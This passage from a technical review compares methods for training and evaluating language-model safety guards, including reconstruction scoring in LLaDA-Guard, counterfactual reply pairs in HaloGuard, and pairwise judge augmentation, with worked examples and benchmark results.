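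When the explanation and the rewrite were separate tasks, as in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, T5 and BART preserved much more of the meaning. But these models are sensitive to small changes. Dropping the written instruction from the rewrite-only version raised similarity by about 14 points in both, as large a change as the one explanations caused.

*AEGIS* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the AEGIS2.0 dataset, gives the rewriter marked words instead of an explanation. A detector marks the harmful spans and rates their severity, and a general language model uses the marks to rewrite the text. With the marks, BERTScore rose from 0.82 to 0.90 and measured toxicity fell from 0.84 to 0.35. A language model judging the same rewrites rated their meaning closer to the original when the marks were used, but scored the removal of toxicity slightly lower, at 4.00 out of 5 compared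 with 4.37 without the marks. The judge's toxicity rating may be fairer, because the toxicity measure relies partly on the detector that supplied the marks.

Neither study shows that rewriting affects verdicts. Khondaker and colleagues don't score verdicts, and Park and colleagues keep the detector fixed while the rewriter works, so the rewriting can't change the detector.

### What learning to rewrite might add

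A safe rewrite mostly copies its source. In the note to the neighbour, the only change is from "burn" to "report". A model that has learned to copy would have almost no loss on the unchanged words, so most of the training signal would come from choosing what to change and what to replace it with. Those choices overlap heavily with marking the harmful words. A good experiment would therefore compare the rewriting guard with guards trained to mark harmful words, to copy the prompt unchanged, or to give only a label.

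*You Only Prompt Once* (2023) treats toxicity classification, the marking of toxic spans and detoxification as three separate tasks. *SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to combining them, because its system learns both to recognize harm and to steer a reply away from it. The system works inside a model that answers questions about text and images. Before each token, a single linear layer reads the model's hidden state and estimates whether the reply is about to become unsafe. If the estimate exceeds 0.8, a small adapter redirects the reply for the next eight tokens, or longer if the risk persists.

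The researchers cut off harmful replies just before the first risky token, then add a transition, such as "I should stop here", and a safe continuation. The adapter learns from these replies, which are rewritten from the middle onwards.

Ma and colleagues first train the recognizer, with the underlying model frozen. They then freeze the recognizer and train the adapter, so learning to write safe continuations can't change the recognizer's weights. In use, the adapter alters the hidden states that the recognizer reads, but only after the recognizer raises its first warning.

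The recognizer reached an F1 of 0.90 on pairs of safe and unsafe replies to the same XSTest prompts. That is a good score for a single linear layer, but the rewriting task cannot have contributed to it. To test whether rewriting helps, Ma and colleagues could train some of the same weights on both tasks and compare the result with a recognizer trained alone.

A rewrite can also help a guard at run time, without being a training target. *SRD-GUARD* (2026) rewrites each prompt before scoring it, to expose any harmful aim hidden by misleading context. It tested three components by removing each in turn, and the rewriter made the most difference to how many attacks the system stopped. The rewrite serves as a rationale written before the verdict, but the experiment doesn't show what a guard would learn from producing it.

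### Scoring a text by reconstructing it

LLaDA-Guard, the 8-billion-parameter safety model in *Safety Reconstructed*, rebuilds text as part of classifying it. For each label, it assumes the label is correct and measures how well it can predict the text. Its base model, LLaDA, is a masked diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides.

To judge a prompt, the guard goes through these steps:

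1. It places the label "unsafe" beside the prompt and hides a random 15% of the prompt's tokens.
2. It adds up the log-probabilities it gives to the hidden tokens, then scales the total up to the length of the whole prompt.
3. It repeats this with two more random selections and averages the three results.
4. It does the same with the label "safe" and subtracts that average from the first.

The score is

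s = ℓ(text | unsafe) − ℓ(text | safe),

where ℓ is the average for each label. A positive score means that "unsafe" explains the text better, and the logistic function turns s into a probability. To judge a reply, the guard hides only tokens in the reply and keeps the prompt visible.

Suppose the note to the neighbour has 20 tokens, so each selection hides three, and the guard uses the same selections for both labels. One selection hides "burn", to which the model assigns twice the probability under "unsafe" as under "safe". It assigns every other hidden token the same probability under both labels. The selection that hides "burn" contributes (20/3) × ln 2, or about 4.6, and the other two contribute nothing. The average of the three is about 1.5, which corresponds to an 82% probability that the prompt is unsafe.

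With three selections at 15%, each word has a 61% chance of never being hidden. The guard therefore can't rely on reconstructing the one revealing word, and the label has to affect its predictions for other words too. This sampling seems to do little damage, since F1 on validation data stayed within about three points across a wide range of masking rates and numbers of selections.

### What LLaDA-Guard learns

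The training loss is

L = L(verdict) + λ · L(reconstruction).

The verdict loss pushes s towards the correct label. The reconstruction loss makes the original text more likely under its correct label. Because the verdict loss depends on the predicted words, every hidden word helps train the verdict, whereas a rationale can reduce the verdict's share of the loss.

The model learns to restore harmful words when the label is "unsafe" and harmless words when the label is "safe". It never trains on a safe version of a harmful prompt, so its ability to rewrite is a by-product. Even a large improvement in its verdicts would therefore not show that training on rewrites helps.

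The main ablation asks the same trained model for a verdict in the ordinary way, by predicting the word "safe" or "unsafe" after the text. The table gives F1 for that method and for reconstruction:

| Test set | Predicting the verdict word | Reconstructing the text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 75.7 | 77.6 | +1.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 73.4 | 75.1 | +1.7 |
| XSTest prompts | 88.6 | 88.8 | +0.2 |
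| BeaverTails replies | 73.4 | 82.2 | +8.8 |
| XSTest replies | 85.1 | 92.8 | +7.7 |

(The ablation prints 83.3 for reconstruction on BeaverTails, but the printed change and the main results both give 82.2.)

Reconstruction adds 4.1 points on average, nearly all of it on replies. Both methods use the same weights, so the comparison measures the effect of how the guard computes its verdict, not the effect of training. The comparison probably favours reconstruction, because the training described in the paper optimizes the reconstruction score and not the verdict word. DT-Guard may have had a similar disadvantage when it answered in a format it hadn't been trained on.

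The ablations don't include the same LLaDA model fine-tuned only to predict the verdict word, a comparison that would show what the reconstruction method adds as a whole. They also don't include a version with λ set to zero, which would show whether the separate reconstruction loss helps.

The researchers also tested whether guards judge a harmless reply by its prompt, which is a spurious cue. They paired each of 250 safe replies first with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. The unsafe prompt raised the share of replies flagged by 6 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 42 for Qwen3Guard. But the share hardly changed for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use different instructions for prompts and replies, so a guard can evidently avoid this cue without reconstructing text.

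### Localizing and replacing the harmful words

To find the harmful words, LLaDA-Guard hides one token at a time and recalculates the score. A token's importance is the original score minus the score with that token hidden. If hiding "burn" lowers the score from 1.5 to 0.2, its importance is 1.3. This method comes closer than attention weights to testing what produced the verdict, because it measures a change in the score itself.

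To rewrite a text, the guard replaces the most important tokens first and stops when Qwen3Guard accepts the result or it reaches a limit. At the highest limit tested, Qwen3Guard accepted 99% of the rewritten prompts from XSTest, 55% from ToxicChat and 17% from the OpenAI Moderation set. *Safety Reconstructed* reports an average of 60.7%, although these three figures average 57.0%. Choosing tokens by LLaDA-Guard's attention instead gave 53.0%.

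A rewrite that another guard accepts may not keep the user's meaning. In one example, the model rewrote a request for the best ways to cause the end of the world as a request for the best ways to understand the concept of the universe, which is safe mainly because it is about something else.

### Rewrites as labelled examples

A safety model can learn from rewrites without writing them itself if developers add a harmful text and its safe version to its training data as two labelled examples. Kaushik and colleagues introduced this approach in 2020 as counterfactually augmented data. People edit an example just enough to change its label, so most of the text stays the same and the edit shows which feature determines the label.

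Suppose 90 of the 100 training prompts that contain "neighbour" are unsafe, so the word predicts the label 90% of the time. If the developers add a safe rewrite of each unsafe prompt and keep the word, 90 of the 190 prompts containing it are unsafe, or 47%, and "neighbour" is no longer a useful cue. But if every rewrite replaces "burn", that word still appears only in unsafe prompts, and the guard may keep flagging questions about burning a CD.

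*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) addresses that problem by pairing harmful prompts about subjects such as chlorine gas or malware with harmless ones on the same subject that keep the alarming vocabulary but change the intent. The pairs cover every category of harm in the guard's policy, and its developers describe them as its main defence against judging prompts by keywords.

### Matched replies and the prompt shortcut

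In the next version, *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) apply the method to replies. They trained a guard with 0.8 billion parameters to score a reply after every token, so that an operator can stop the reply as soon as it turns harmful. Almost 98% of the unsafe replies in the original training data were harmful from the first token, so the guard could do well in training by judging the prompt and ignoring the reply. A rewrite would have to remove the cue that comes from the prompt.

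The researchers tested for this with 332 prompts, each with one safe reply and one reply that turns harmful partway through. The guard judged both replies correctly for only 13.9% of the prompts. It flagged both for 45.8% and neither for 40.4%, and it never flagged the safe reply alone. It apparently based its decisions on the prompt, which both replies shared.

They then wrote 106,043 new replies in matched pairs, with similar wording and length. About half of the unsafe replies begin with harmless text. They fine-tuned a copy of the guard on these pairs and averaged its weights with those of the original. Average F1 on six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false alarms fell from 1,465 to 912.

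The pairs alone didn't produce this gain. In an earlier round of the same experiment, the copy trained on the new replies scored 69.1, lower than the original guard. Training a new guard on the old and new data together gave 70.7. Only averaging raised F1, which the researchers attribute to its restoring the scale of the scores while keeping most of what the copy had learned. Averaging also lost part of the improvement in judging the reply. In another such comparison, the copy alone caught 72.6% of the replies that turned harmful partway through, compared with 47.6% after averaging.

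The reported gain is probably an overestimate. Lenin and colleagues partly based their new examples on the guard's errors on the six benchmarks. They excluded benchmark items and close copies, but the new data still targets the weaknesses those benchmarks measure. They also don't report results for a guard trained on the same amount of new but unpaired data and then averaged in the same way, which would show how much the pairing contributes.

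Two failed attempts show what can go wrong when building pairs of safe and unsafe replies. In one, the researchers relabelled 19,033 borderline replies as safe without adding matching unsafe ones. The false-alarm rate halved, but recall fell by 17 points, apparently because the guard had come to treat whole topics as safe. In the other, different language models wrote the safe and unsafe replies. Accuracy on the matched pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but F1 on the benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. The researchers suspect that the guard had partly learned to recognize each model's style. Training a guard on harmful prompts written by people and safe rewrites written by a machine carries the same risk.

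### Comparing two replies as an extra task

A judge can also learn from a matched pair by comparing the two replies directly. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models to check replies against six criteria, such as criminality and factual correctness. For each training reply, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote another that should get the opposite label. A second model compared the two replies in both orders, and the researchers kept the pair only if both answers agreed with the original label. They trained the judge both to label single replies and to choose which of two replies meets the criterion, but in use it judges only single replies.

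The comparison task raised average macro F1 from 87.9 to 90.4. On criminality, the criterion closest to a guard model's work, the score rose from 89.4 to 91.3. On whether a reply leaks unsafe content, it rose from 88.6 to 89.6, about as much as scores varied between repeated runs of the same judge. The task also added training examples. The researchers didn't report results for a judge trained on the new replies one at a time, with their labels, so the benefit could come from the comparisons or just from the added replies.

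Training on both tasks together beat averaging two separately trained models, which reached 86.6 at best. Zangooei and colleagues explain this with an approximation that treats each loss as quadratic. Along one direction in the space of weights, joint training ends at

θ = (w · h₁ · θ₁ + (1 − w) · h₂ · θ₂) / (w · h₁ + (1 − w) · h₂),

where θ₁ is the best value for single verdicts, θ₂ is the best value for comparisons, and w is the share of training data made up of single verdicts. The curvatures h₁ and h₂ measure how sharply each loss rises away from its best value. Suppose θ₁ is 0, θ₂ is 1, w is one half, and the curvatures are 9 and 1. Joint training ends at 0.1, close to the best value for verdicts, whereas averaging the two models gives 0.5. An extra task therefore costs the verdict little in any direction where the extra task's own loss is nearly flat. The same reasoning would apply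 to rationales or marked words.

In HaloGuard 2.0, by contrast, averaging helped and mixed training didn't. The analysis by Zangooei and colleagues may explain this too. It favours joint training when the pairs come from the original training items, as theirs do, and averaging when the two sets of data differ. HaloGuard's new replies came from a list of the guard's mistakes and were 50% unsafe, compared with 30% for the original data. The averaging methods also differ. HaloGuard's second model started from the first, while Zangooei and colleagues trained their two models separately.
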